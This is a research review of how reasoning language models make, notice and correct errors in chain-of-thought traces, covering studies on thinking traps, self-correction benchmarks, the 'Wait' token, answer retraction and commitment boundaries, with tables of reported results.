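Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, tried to locate the mistake in the opening, which none of these experiments does. They call an early wrong commitment a "thinking trap" when later reflection and checking fail to revise it. They collected 6,000 traces from four models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, on 1,500 mathematics problems that at least one of the models had failed.

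The researchers split each trace into paragraphs and gave it to a judge model, GLM-4.7, together with the correct answer. They asked the judge to find the earliest erroneous assumption, unjustified leap or improper simplification that severely restricted the later reasoning. Minor arithmetic slips didn't count. The judge also marked later passages in which the tested model questioned this error, checked it or tried another method. Two people reviewed 100 of the judgments, with 93% agreement.

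The judge found a trap in 89% of 484 sampled failures. The share fell from 93% for Qwen3-4B to 80% for GPT-OSS-120B. In one trap, from a geometry problem, the model assumed that the corners of a polygon lay on a circle and based the rest of its solution on that assumption.

The 89% mainly shows that most failures started with a bad assumption or leap instead of a slip in calculation. The high figure is less striking because any failed derivation has a first mistake, and the judge knew the right answer and was told to identify exactly one trap, though it could also return none. The labels are also noisy. Of Chen and colleagues' 4,680 usable judgments, 406 described a trap that the model never escaped, even though the trace ended in the right answer. The researchers discarded these cases before training their restart method.

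In the remaining data, models often escape traps. For 200 of the problems, only one of the four models failed. These problems contributed 591 traces, 313 of which contained a trap. Each model wrote one trace per problem, so at most 200 of the 313 ended in a wrong answer. In at least 113, the model fell into a trap and still solved the problem, and an analysis of failures alone would miss these recoveries.

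### Cutting before the trap or after it

Chen and colleagues then compared restarts from different points in failed traces, with the same compute budget for each. They cut the traces at the trap, at a later passage where the model was already reconsidering, or at a random point. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

| Model | Cut at the trap | Cut at later reconsideration | Cut at random |
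|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

GPT-OSS-20B was more than two and a half times as likely to succeed when the trap was removed as when it was left in and the model continued from a moment of doubt. All the cuts come from failed traces, so this comparison avoids the bias towards hard problems that would affect a comparison with average accuracy. The result supports the idea that a wrong commitment lowers the chance of success for as long as it stays in the prefix.

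Continuations that still contained the trap succeeded more often when it came early. Their success rate was 16% to 20% when the trap lay in the first fifth of the trace, compared with 10% to 11% when it lay in the last fifth. Jia and Mu found the opposite for planted errors, which propagated more often when they came early. A planted error late in an otherwise correct trace follows a lot of sound reasoning, whereas a late trap in a failed trace may be a sign that the model was already struggling.

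### What the low success rates imply

Even when the trace was cut at the trap, more than four out of five continuations failed, so the trap was not the only obstacle. The problems were already hard, and selecting failed traces favored the harder ones. A model may also repeat the wrong assumption because it still has the same gap in its knowledge and the shortened prefix contains no warning.

Some cuts probably missed the trap. Chen and colleagues predicted its position with a small model they had trained for the purpose. In a test on traces where it detected a trap, the model identified the exact paragraph in only 29% of cases and came within three paragraphs in 55%. More accurate cuts might have raised the success rate.

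The comparison lacks a rate for fresh starts on the same problems, so we can't tell whether the text before the trap also did harm. If GPT-OSS-20B would have solved 17.5% of these problems from scratch, then cutting at the trap removed all the harm of the failed attempt. If it would have solved 40%, the text before the trap was already lowering its chances. The comparison does show that the wrong commitment lowered this model's success rate by about 11 percentage points on problems it was unlikely to solve anyway.

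Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, found something similar for a 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model on competition problems. They restarted failed traces from the last step before the first error and counted a failure as recoverable if at least one of several continuations succeeded. Just over 20% of failures were recoverable. In the rest, every continuation failed even with the error removed, so the model either lacked the ability to solve the problem or needed more attempts.

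### When restarting doesn't pay

Chen and colleagues built a restart method on these findings. The small model reads a trace and predicts where the trap is and how likely the reasoning model is to escape it. If escape looks likely, the trace continues unchanged. Otherwise, the software cuts the trace before the trap and resamples from there. In the worst cases, it also makes the sampling more random or adds an instruction to rethink the problem.

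Averaged over five mathematics and science benchmarks, accuracy rose by 1.7 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, 4.6 for the 8-billion one and 1.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. For GPT-OSS-120B, it fell from 80.6% to 79.2%. The restarts used 31% more tokens overall than the four ordinary attempts they were compared with.

Finding the exact trap didn't always matter much. For GPT-OSS-20B, cutting every trace three quarters of the way through averaged 73.1% on four of the benchmarks, compared with 73.9% for cutting at the predicted points.

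Chen and colleagues explain the largest model's result by noting that its partial traces are often nearly correct, so a restart can throw away useful work. The small model also detected only 56% of the traps in its traces, compared with 99% for the 4-billion-parameter model. In nine cases where Bulut could make an exact comparison, continuing from an already promising prefix always beat a fresh start with the same total number of tokens, typically by about 31 points. We can't infer from this whether to keep a failed prefix.

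### Do errors really start early?

In Chen's data, 44.4% of traps fell in the first fifth of the trace. Zhu and colleagues found an even stronger early concentration using a judge model that labelled each step of a trace as valid or invalid. Over 85% of the transitions from a valid step to an invalid one came in the first 30% of the trace.

Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need*, concluded instead that errors mostly occur later. For each of 500 mathematics questions, they sampled 32 continuations from many points in a right solution and a wrong one. After four tokens, Qwen2.5-Math-7B succeeded in 85.7% of continuations of right solutions and 86.1% of continuations of wrong ones. The rates stayed close until about token 16 and then separated. For Llama-3.1-8B, success from right solutions rose from 54.2% at the start to 96.2% by token 512, while success from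 wrong solutions fell substantially.

These early openings contain almost nothing about the solution. In one example, all 16 answers to a question about packing textbooks begin by restating which probability the question asks for, so the model hasn't yet committed to anything that could be wrong. Bulut's reanalysis of an earlier attempt to predict success from a model's internal states supports this. After four tokens, the predictor ranked a right trace above a wrong one in 85% of pairs from different problems, but in only 50% of pairs from the same problem, which is no better than guessing.

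The studies also measure position on different scales. Ji and colleagues counted tokens in short solutions from models without reasoning training. On one set of hard questions, the solutions they collected from Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 393 tokens, while those from a 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model averaged 3,440. The first 15% of an average R1-Distill solution is about 516 tokens, which is longer than the average Qwen solution. An opening of 500 tokens is therefore "early" for Sun and colleagues but "late" for Ji and colleagues. The findings are compatible if a model first restates the problem, commits to an approach over the next few hundred tokens, and then has difficulty abandoning it.

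Relative position also makes errors in failed traces look earlier than they are. Suppose a model makes a mistake at token 3,000. If it stops at token 6,000, the mistake is halfway through the trace. If it keeps checking and trying alternatives until token 15,000, the same mistake is 20% of the way through. Zhu and colleagues found that wrong traces were much longer than right ones, and that most of the extra text came after the first error. Reasoning models also tend to work out an interim answer and then reexamine it, so a mistake made late in the first attempt can still count as early in the whole trace. Researchers could measure the distance from the first error to the first candidate answer to tell whether an error came early in the first attempt or only looks early because the trace continued, but none of these studies does this.

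Reasoning may start to go wrong before a model has clearly committed to an answer. *AbductionBench* (2026) tests eight models on finding the best explanation for a set of observations. From the first steps, before the model has settled on a hypothesis, traces that end in a wrong answer contain more unresolved contradictions than traces that end in a right one. Around the middle, the wrong traces also contain more backtracking and expressions of uncertainty. But the benchmark compares right and wrong traces within each dataset, not within each question, so harder questions could produce both the contradictions and the wrong answers.

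## Self-correction benchmarks and what they measure

Studies of whether language models can correct themselves often seem to contradict each other, partly because they test different abilities under the same name. With the shirt solution that ends at $48, for example, some benchmarks would have the model review its finished solution. Others would have it judge only whether the solution is wrong, or which step is wrong. Others would stop the text right after "40 × 1.2 = 48" and have the model continue, with no instruction to check anything.

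A good score on one of these tasks doesn't predict a good score on another. A model may have no reason to doubt its answer until it is asked to review it. During review, a model can also reach the right answer without finding the wrong step, while Yang and colleagues' models often failed to recover from thoughts they could recognise as unhelpful. Review benchmarks usually include right answers that the model can change to wrong ones, but many other tests contain only errors, so a model that called everything wrong would score well on them.

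A strong model can now find errors in someone else's work fairly easily under good conditions. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to judge other models' mathematics. The judge identified the exact first wrong step in 85 of 100 flawed solutions and accepted 97 of 100 sound ones. But it had a reference solution for comparison, which a model doesn't have while solving a problem.

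### Reviewing a finished answer

Suppose a model answers a share a of questions correctly. When it reviews its answers, it fixes a share f of the wrong ones and spoils a share s of the right ones. Its accuracy is then

a·(1 − s) + (1 − a)·f

A round of review is one step of the two-state formula for errors and recoveries, where a is the model's accuracy before review, s is the share of right answers it spoils, and f is the share of wrong answers it fixes. Review raises accuracy only if (1 − a)·f is larger than a·s. A model that starts at 95%, fixes half its errors and spoils 5% of its right answers drops to about 93%. At the same rates, a model that starts at 35% rises to about 66%.

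In some early studies that reported large gains, a program compared each answer with the correct one and asked for a revision only if the answer was wrong, so s was zero by design. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested models with and without this check. The table shows accuracy with up to two rounds of review.

| Model and questions | No review | Review only if wrong | Model decides |
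|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school arithmetic | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school arithmetic | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Even the largest gain could have come without any reasoning about the error. The common-sense questions have five options, so if GPT-3.5 had picked at random from those it hadn't tried, two rounds would have fixed half its errors and raised its accuracy to about 88%. Without the help, GPT-3.5 changed many right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often looked relevant and the request for a review pushed the model to switch.

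Huang and colleagues found other unfair comparisons. One earlier study had several copies of a model debate their answers and credited the debate with the improvement. When both methods used nine responses, debate reached 83.0% on school arithmetic, while a majority vote reached 88.2%. In another study, the first prompt left out instructions that the review prompt contained. When they put those instructions in the first prompt, the initial score rose to 81.8%, and review lowered it to 75.1%.

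*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys work published up to May 2024. It finds no reliable evidence that prompting alone enables models to correct themselves on general tasks. Prompting alone did work on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as those whose answers split into parts that the model can check separately. Models also corrected themselves when given reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running code, or after large-scale fine-tuning. Kamoi and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is producing good feedback. Their survey predates reasoning models, whose reinforcement learning can also train them to correct errors.

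### What newer models gain from review

Newer models often benefit from review, especially when they can check the answer directly. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to revise their answers without outside feedback. One task was SAT, in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding them can be hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. Another task used expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The shares below are calculated from the paper's counts of changed answers.

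| Model | SAT: wrong answers fixed | SAT: right answers spoiled | HLE: wrong answers fixed | HLE: right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 1% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 1% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

Accuracy rose in every case, by 1 to 7 points on HLE. But on HLE, four of the models abandoned more than half of their right answers. Their accuracy still rose because they had started with far more wrong answers than right ones. This looks more like guessing again than like correction. Stav and colleagues didn't compare review with independent extra attempts, so it's unclear whether a majority vote over such attempts would have raised accuracy more.

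The same arithmetic explains why review can do the most harm on easy questions, where models start with more right answers that they can change to wrong ones. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials science problems, five models running without thinking worsened 342 answers by reviewing them and improved 233. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones.

Reasoning models tend to gain little from an added review. Gemini Pro (version 2.5 or 3, depending on the task) improved from 97% to 100% on SAT, but by less than 1.5 points on HLE and on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also reports marginal gains for reasoning models, although its main example is DeepSeek-V3, which most researchers would class as a non-reasoning model. Reasoning models probably gain little because they have already reviewed their answers within the trace.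 A further review then measures only how many of the remaining errors the model can fix, so a small gain isn't evidence that it corrects itself poorly.

### Trying again and failing the same way

A model may also score higher after reflection because it gets another try. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write trick questions for a psychological test. Each question needed one right answer and a tempting wrong one, and couldn't copy an existing test question. Three judge models checked the questions. When a question failed, the model that wrote it had to explain the failure and try again.

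The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. It couldn't have fallen, because the models retried only the questions that had failed. Early studies that used the correct answers to decide what to retry worked the same way. Just asking for a replacement worked about as well as two of the three reflection methods. The reasoning models gained no more than the others.

Of the 567 retries that failed again, 484 (85%) failed in the same way as the original question. Some repetition is inevitable when a few kinds of failure are very common, and Weatherhead and colleagues estimate that chance alone would produce 75%. The excess of about 11 points is real but much smaller than the 85% suggests. Human reviewers also agreed only moderately with the judge models.

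In one example, OpenAI's o4-mini mentioned the ban on existing test questions but then proposed a well-known puzzle about lily pads, wrongly claiming that it wasn't part of the test. On the retry, it justified the same puzzle and proposed it again.

### The same error in two roles

In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ-32B recognised flaws in its own reasoning in 17.3% of trials, compared with 44.1% for another model's reasoning. Models might be worse at finding their own errors than other models' errors, but the two rates are for different errors. A model's own errors come from problems that it got wrong, and it may be able to solve the problems that another model got wrong.

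Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, removes this difference by using the same error twice. In one condition, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3, and the model replies. In the other, the user asks only the question, and the experimenter writes "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. If the model corrects the user's error but not the identical one in its own reply, the failure can't be due to missing knowledge. The blind spot measures the gap:

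blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's role) / (share corrected in the user's role)

If a model corrects 80% of errors when they are presented as the user's and 28% when the same errors are presented as its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. Because the measure is a ratio, a model that corrects 20% and 7% gets the same score, even though it corrects few errors in either case.

Tsui tested 14 open models that either had no reasoning training or had thinking switched off, and found an average blind spot of 64.5%. The errors came from three sets: trivial questions, school arithmetic with a planted mistake, and real mistakes from model-written solutions to harder mathematics problems. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer, including when "Wait" followed the error in the model's reply.

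| Errors | User's role | Model's role | Model's role, plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School arithmetic | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Individual models varied widely around the averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 98% of the errors presented as its own, while Qwen3-14B with thinking switched off corrected 0.4%.

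The two conditions differ in the error's position in the conversation as well as its apparent author. After a user's message, the model starts a new reply, whereas after "The answer is 3" in its own reply, it can stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of role from that of position. Some of the blind spot may therefore reflect where models usually stop writing.

### Why "Wait" works

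Appending "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also reduced it, but by less. "Wait" gives the model no information about the error, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these mistakes.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five datasets commonly used to train ordinary chat models, the median example contained no correction markers, such as "wait", "but" or "hmm". In two large sets of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning traces are much longer and "but" has other uses, so these counts exaggerate the difference in actual corrections.

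Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. The blind spot is the model's tendency to miss errors presented as its own that it corrects when they are presented as the user's. On school arithmetic, the model corrected 36.3% of errors presented as its own, up from 1.9% before training. It corrected 55.6% of those presented as the user's, down from 65.2%. That drop also shrinks the measured blind spot, but most of the reduction came from the model correcting its own errors more often. More than 98% of the training traces weren't about mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of reconsidering.

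Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some were negative, meaning the models corrected errors more often when the errors appeared in their own role. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found a less uniform pattern when it measured whether models explicitly flagged an error. Changing the role of the text that contained the error didn't help GPT-OSS-20B, which already flagged 76.7% of errors. But it raised Qwen3-30B's rate by 30 percentage points, from 53.3%, even though the model was running in reasoning mode.

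Tsui studied how the role affects correction by comparing the internal states of two small models after the same error came from the user or from the model itself. Shifting the states along the average difference makes those for the model's own error more like those for a user's error. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the correction rate on school arithmetic from 1.9% to 25.8%, while shifting them in a random direction had no effect. "Wait" barely moved the states along the average difference, so it probably works in some other way.

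### Errors the model really made

Tsui measured the blind spot using errors inserted on purpose. Another test used errors that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as the user's. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the set of errors.

Changing the role led these models to correct at most about one in nine of their own errors, so the 64.5% does not show that a model could fix most of its mistakes if it treated them as someone else's. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 57.6% of the real mistakes in the harder mathematics set when they appeared in the user's role, but only 6.4% of its own mistakes from another mathematics benchmark. Leaving out the hardest problems raised the second figure to 12.5%, based on 64 cases.

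The formula is not useful here because the experiment includes only errors that the model failed to correct. The model's success rate in its own role is therefore zero, and the blind spot is 100% by definition. Tsui describes the 64.5% as a property of the controlled design, not an estimate of how often models fail in practice, and treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. But some of these corrections may be lucky second attempts, since the experiment doesn't compare them with fresh solutions to the same problems.

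The large difference between inserted errors and a model's own errors makes sense if its own errors tend to occur near the limits of its ability. The model's role in the conversation would then matter less than whether it can solve the problem. Larger models might do better, but the test of models' own errors didn't include any.

### Noticing an error and repairing it

Theron tested whether models notice their errors as they write. Four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters worked through mathematics problems and rated their confidence after every step. They wrote 2,017 solutions containing an error on problems that they solved only some of the time.

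Average confidence at the first wrong step was between 95% and 99.9%, almost the same as in sound solutions. Comparing the confidence ratings of a wrong step and a sound one at the same position identified the wrong one only 50% to 56% of the time, where chance is 50%.

Theron then cut the solutions after the wrong step, changed the stated confidence to 95% or 10%, and let the models continue. As a control, Theron did the same with correct solutions. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer.

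| Model | Wrong step, 95% | Wrong step, 10% | Sound step, 95% | Sound step, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

Low confidence helped every model repair errors, but it also led every model to abandon sound work. For Llama, doubt raised accuracy by 10.2 points after a wrong step and lowered it by 13.0 after a sound one. An outside monitor that inserted such doubt would therefore have to be right in at least 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0) = 56% of its alarms to improve accuracy. *Self-Correction Bench* uses "Wait" only after errors, so its success there does not show whether it would also lead models to abandon sound work.

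Theron concludes that the main bottleneck is noticing errors, not repairing them. The confidence ratings support the claim that models have trouble noticing errors, but the models had trouble repairing them too. Even when the inserted text included an explicit statement that the step contained an error, the models reached the right answer in only 13% to 43% of continuations. Theron acknowledges that the ratings may miss doubts that the models represent internally but don't express as a percentage.

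### Answers that a model could have retracted

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested whether models retract wrong factual answers that conflict with their other answers. They asked models questions like "Name a politician who was born in New York City." If a model answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it separately where Clinton was born. They kept only the wrong answers that the model's separate replies contradicted, then let the model continue from its original answer. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters retracted only 1.5% to 26% of these answers.

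Zhang and colleagues had found the same gap in GPT-4, which made claims it could identify as false. To explain this gap, Yang and Jia trained a probe on the models' internal states for right and wrong answers to unrelated trivia questions. They call the probe's output the model's momentary belief that an answer is correct. On the new questions, the probe was poor at telling right answers from wrong ones but much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. So the states after "Hillary Clinton" could resemble those after a right answer, even though the model could recall a different birthplace when asked.

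When Yang and Jia pushed these states towards "wrong", the models retracted more than 70% of their answers, including right ones. Pushing the states towards "right" almost eliminated retractions. When Llama-3.1-8B made an intermediate mistake in an arithmetic solution, pushing it towards "wrong" at that point led to the right final answer in 20% of cases.

Sometimes the models failed to retract an answer because they stopped too soon. Llama ended its sentence immediately after the answer in 74% of the cases about people's birthplaces and professions. When Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the answer, so that the model had to write more about the person, retractions of wrong answers rose from 26% to 57%. The same change made no difference on questions about celebrities' children.

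Training helped more consistently. After Yang and Jia trained Llama to state whether its answer was correct, it rejected 85% of its wrong answers to the first kind of question and 90% of those to the second. But about 22% of the answers it rejected for the first kind were right. The original probe became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which suggests that training changed more than the model's wording. Yang and Jia did not study reasoning models, which they note often retract answers but also explore alternatives unnecessarily.

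## Tracking the answer through unaltered traces

Reasoning models often reconsider their answers even when no one has planted an error or asked them to review their work. Researchers can track this in unaltered traces by listing the candidate answers the model states, or by cutting the trace at successive points and making the model answer at each one.

### The answers a model writes down

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) listed the candidate answers in traces from eight open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model wrote 3,427 traces on five sets of mathematics problems: the American competitions AIME (2024 and 2025) and AMC, OlympiadBench, and MATH-500, the easiest of the five. A language model read each trace and recorded every line that answered the question or came within one trivial step of doing so. People checked 426 of these extracted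 answers and accepted about 94%.

Kang and colleagues call the text between two successive candidate answers a reflection. If the candidate answers in a trace for the shirt problem are 48, 48, 50 and 50, the trace contains three reflections. The answer stays wrong through the first, becomes correct in the second, and stays correct through the third.

Over 90% of reflections kept the previous answer, and in most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Averaged over the five sets, final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first answers, although the text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens. Kang and colleagues conclude that reflections mostly confirm an answer and rarely correct one, but most reflections had no error to correct because most first answers were already right.

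### Counting only the answers that needed fixing

Suppose that 70 of 100 first answers are right and 73 final answers are. Reflection has added only 3 points, but it could only have helped with the 30 wrong answers. It recovered 3 of those 30, or 10%. In general,

net recovery = (final accuracy − first accuracy) / (100% − first accuracy)

This is a net figure because models also change right answers to wrong ones. If the model corrected five answers and made two right ones wrong, the net recovery would still be 10%, but the recovery rate would be 5 in 30, or 17%.

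The share of reflections that correct an answer is a poor measure of how often models recover. If each of the 100 traces states five candidate answers, the four after the first are reflections, so there are 400 in total. Three corrections would be 0.75% of those reflections, even though they fix 10% of the wrong first answers. A model that states 48 and then the correct answer, 50, four times has recovered completely, but three of its four reflections count as confirmations.

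The same calculation with the accuracies that Kang and colleagues report gives the following results.

| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Net recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% |
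| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% |
| Magistral Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% |

These rates are still low, but they are several times higher than the "under 2%" figure. They also vary greatly between problem sets. On the 2024 AIME, net recovery ranged from −3% to 9%, so one model's reflections did slightly more harm than good. On MATH-500, it ranged from 29% to 67%.

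The MATH-500 figures may be too high. Only 5% to 16% of the first answers on that set were wrong, and about 6% of the extracted answers were faulty. If the extractor misreads a correct first answer, the model seems to have made an error and fixed it later. Such misreadings are more likely on MATH-500, where many answers are fractions or other expressions, than on the AIME, where all answers are whole numbers.

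Stopping the model early gives a more direct test. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect candidate answers and used it to end Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first one. This cut token use by 30% but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. So the text after the first candidate answer prevented about a fifth of the errors Qwen3-8B made when stopped there, close to the 19% in the table.

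Lists of candidate answers also miss every mistake that a model fixes before it states an answer. If the model writes "add the 20% back", then abandons that step and computes 50, its first candidate is right and the data show no recovery. On the 2025 AIME, DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote an average of 11,823 tokens before its first candidate and 3,558 after it, so most of its opportunities to recover came before the first answer on the list.

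### Training on traces with more reflection

Training on long traces full of reflections helps a lot, which is puzzling if reflections fix few answers. Kang and colleagues studied this using traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that stated the right answer more than six times. They made six versions of each trace, cutting it after the first through the sixth candidate answer, and had the model that produced it write a final answer from each cut. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B separately on each version. Every training set contained 28 million tokens, so the set with six candidates per trace covered about half as many problems as the set with one.

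With traces from Qwen3-8B, training on six candidates instead of one raised accuracy by 4.05 points on average. More accurate first answers contributed 3.75 of those points, and better use of reflection contributed 0.3. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, they contributed 2.65 and 1.15 points, respectively. Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated solutions expose the model to several approaches to the same problem, which helps it get new problems right the first time.

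Most of the reflections in these traces confirmed a right answer, so the traces may have contained too few corrections to learn from. The researchers tested this in a second experiment, using about 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had written both one trace that corrected a wrong candidate and another whose candidates were all right. Varying the share of problems represented by the corrective trace from 0% to 100% made almost no difference. After stating a wrong candidate, the fine-tuned Llama models got the next one right 5% to 6% of the time and the Qwen models about 4% to 5%, with no consistent trend.

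Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in two other models. It raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 4.6 points in a 32-billion-parameter one, while the gain from reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. But fewer first answers were wrong after training, so even an unchanged gain from reflection would mean the models recovered from a larger share of their errors.

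### Forcing an answer after every sentence

Scalena and colleagues forced answers after every sentence in traces from GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B, on problems in mathematics, logic and science. Their threshold for a guess was halfway between the model's confidence without a trace and its confidence with the full trace. If these were 30% and 90%, the threshold would be 60%.

Confidence tended to jump rather than build gradually. In GPT-OSS-20B's MATH-500 traces, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The position of the largest rise, called the commitment boundary, depended more on the model than on the task. Across problem sets, it came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in Gemma's traces and after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS-20B's.

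In many traces, the model held at least one confident guess before the boundary and then revised it. In GPT-OSS-20B's MATH-500 traces, these guesses had an average probability of 0.69. Traces that contained them were more than twice as long as those that went directly to the final answer (688 tokens versus 306). A list of stated answers can miss these revisions because the model may never write the guess down.

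The guesses were also consistent across attempts. When GPT-OSS-20B solved the same MATH-500 problem twice, typically 71% of the distinct intermediate guesses in the two traces appeared in both. Many wrong guesses therefore seem to come from the problem rather than from chance. This may be one reason restarting a failed trace often leads to another failure.

To test whether the text after the boundary matters, Scalena and colleagues changed numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's AIME traces by up to 5 in either direction and forced the model to answer again. In one condition, they changed numbers before the boundary and removed everything after it. In the other, they changed only the numbers after the boundary. The table shows how often the model kept its original answer.

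| Share of numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is uneven in one respect, because a model that read a corrupted beginning had no later text that could correct it, while a model that read a corrupted ending still had the whole original derivation. Adding a corrupted beginning followed by the original ending would make the experiment more balanced. Changing half of the later numbers still altered 28% of the answers, so the model wasn't ignoring the later text. That text normally doesn't change the answer because the two are normally consistent.

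### Which traces the boundary describes

Scalena and colleagues analysed only traces in which reasoning clearly helped. They dropped a trace if the model could already answer correctly without it, or if the full trace raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 50 percentage points. They measured confidence from the first token of the answer, so they also dropped traces in which a different intermediate answer began with the same token. For example, 420 and 49 can both begin with the token "4". Such overlaps occurred in about 9% of traces overall, but in 57% of Gemma's traces on the 2025 AIME.

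These filters make sense for studying how reasoning produces an answer, but they limit what we can learn about recovery from the boundary. When a model finishes with a confident wrong answer, it assigns little probability to the correct one, so the confidence filter should remove that trace. The remaining traces mostly show how models reach right answers, so we can't use them to measure how often models keep a wrong answer or abandon a right one.

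### Checks that find nothing wrong

The study calls the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning it accompanies the answer without influencing it. This text often looks like real deliberation. Sentences beginning with words such as "wait" or "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it, so these words don't indicate that the answer is still open.

A check that finds no error should leave the answer unchanged. Suppose that 90 of 100 traces have the right answer at the boundary, and later checks fix 2 of the other 10. In the remaining 98 traces, the checks seem useless. But nobody can tell in advance which 2 traces need them, and skipping the checks everywhere would leave those 2 errors, a fifth of the total, uncorrected.

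Scalena and colleagues tested something close to this by stopping GPT-OSS-20B when a classifier detected a final guess. Stopping at the first detection preserved 89% of the model's accuracy on MATH-500, and waiting for five detections in a row preserved 98%. On logic puzzles, early stopping lowered accuracy from 97% to as low as 86%. Some of this loss comes from mistakenly stopping before the boundary, so the full drop overstates the value of the later checks. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the later text might serve other purposes, such as making the model's confidence more accurate or helping it with follow-up questions.

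Better evidence comes from inserting an error and checking whether the model corrects it. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, inserted a false correction at 90 points where a 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model already had the right answer. In the inserted sentence, the model claimed to have made an error and gave a wrong answer instead. The model was right in only 32.2% of cases when forced to answer immediately afterwards, but in 93.6% when allowed to continue, almost as often as without the false correction (94.4%).

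So reasoning that would have changed nothing in the original trace could correct a mistake when one was present. The mistake was planted, and the model had already solved the problem, which probably made the mistake easier to reject.

### Accuracy that keeps rising

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut traces from five Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models at every tenth of their length and recorded the probability of each answer option. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose from 31–42% without a trace to 49–73% with the full trace, and the rise was steepest in the last 40%. The same was true on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions with up to ten options each. If models generally committed by the middle of the trace, forced answers should have improved little after that.

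The content of the traces caused this improvement. When Ballon and colleagues replaced a trace with random tokens, accuracy stayed within about 4 points of its starting level. A trace from a different question raised accuracy by at most 3 points and in one case lowered it by 18.

Averaging explains part of the conflict. If one trace jumps to the right answer after 30% of its length, another after 60% and a third after 90%, each jump is abrupt but average accuracy rises steadily. But a steep late rise in the average still requires many traces to jump late. Filtering may explain some of the rest, because Ballon and colleagues kept the traces that ended in wrong answers.

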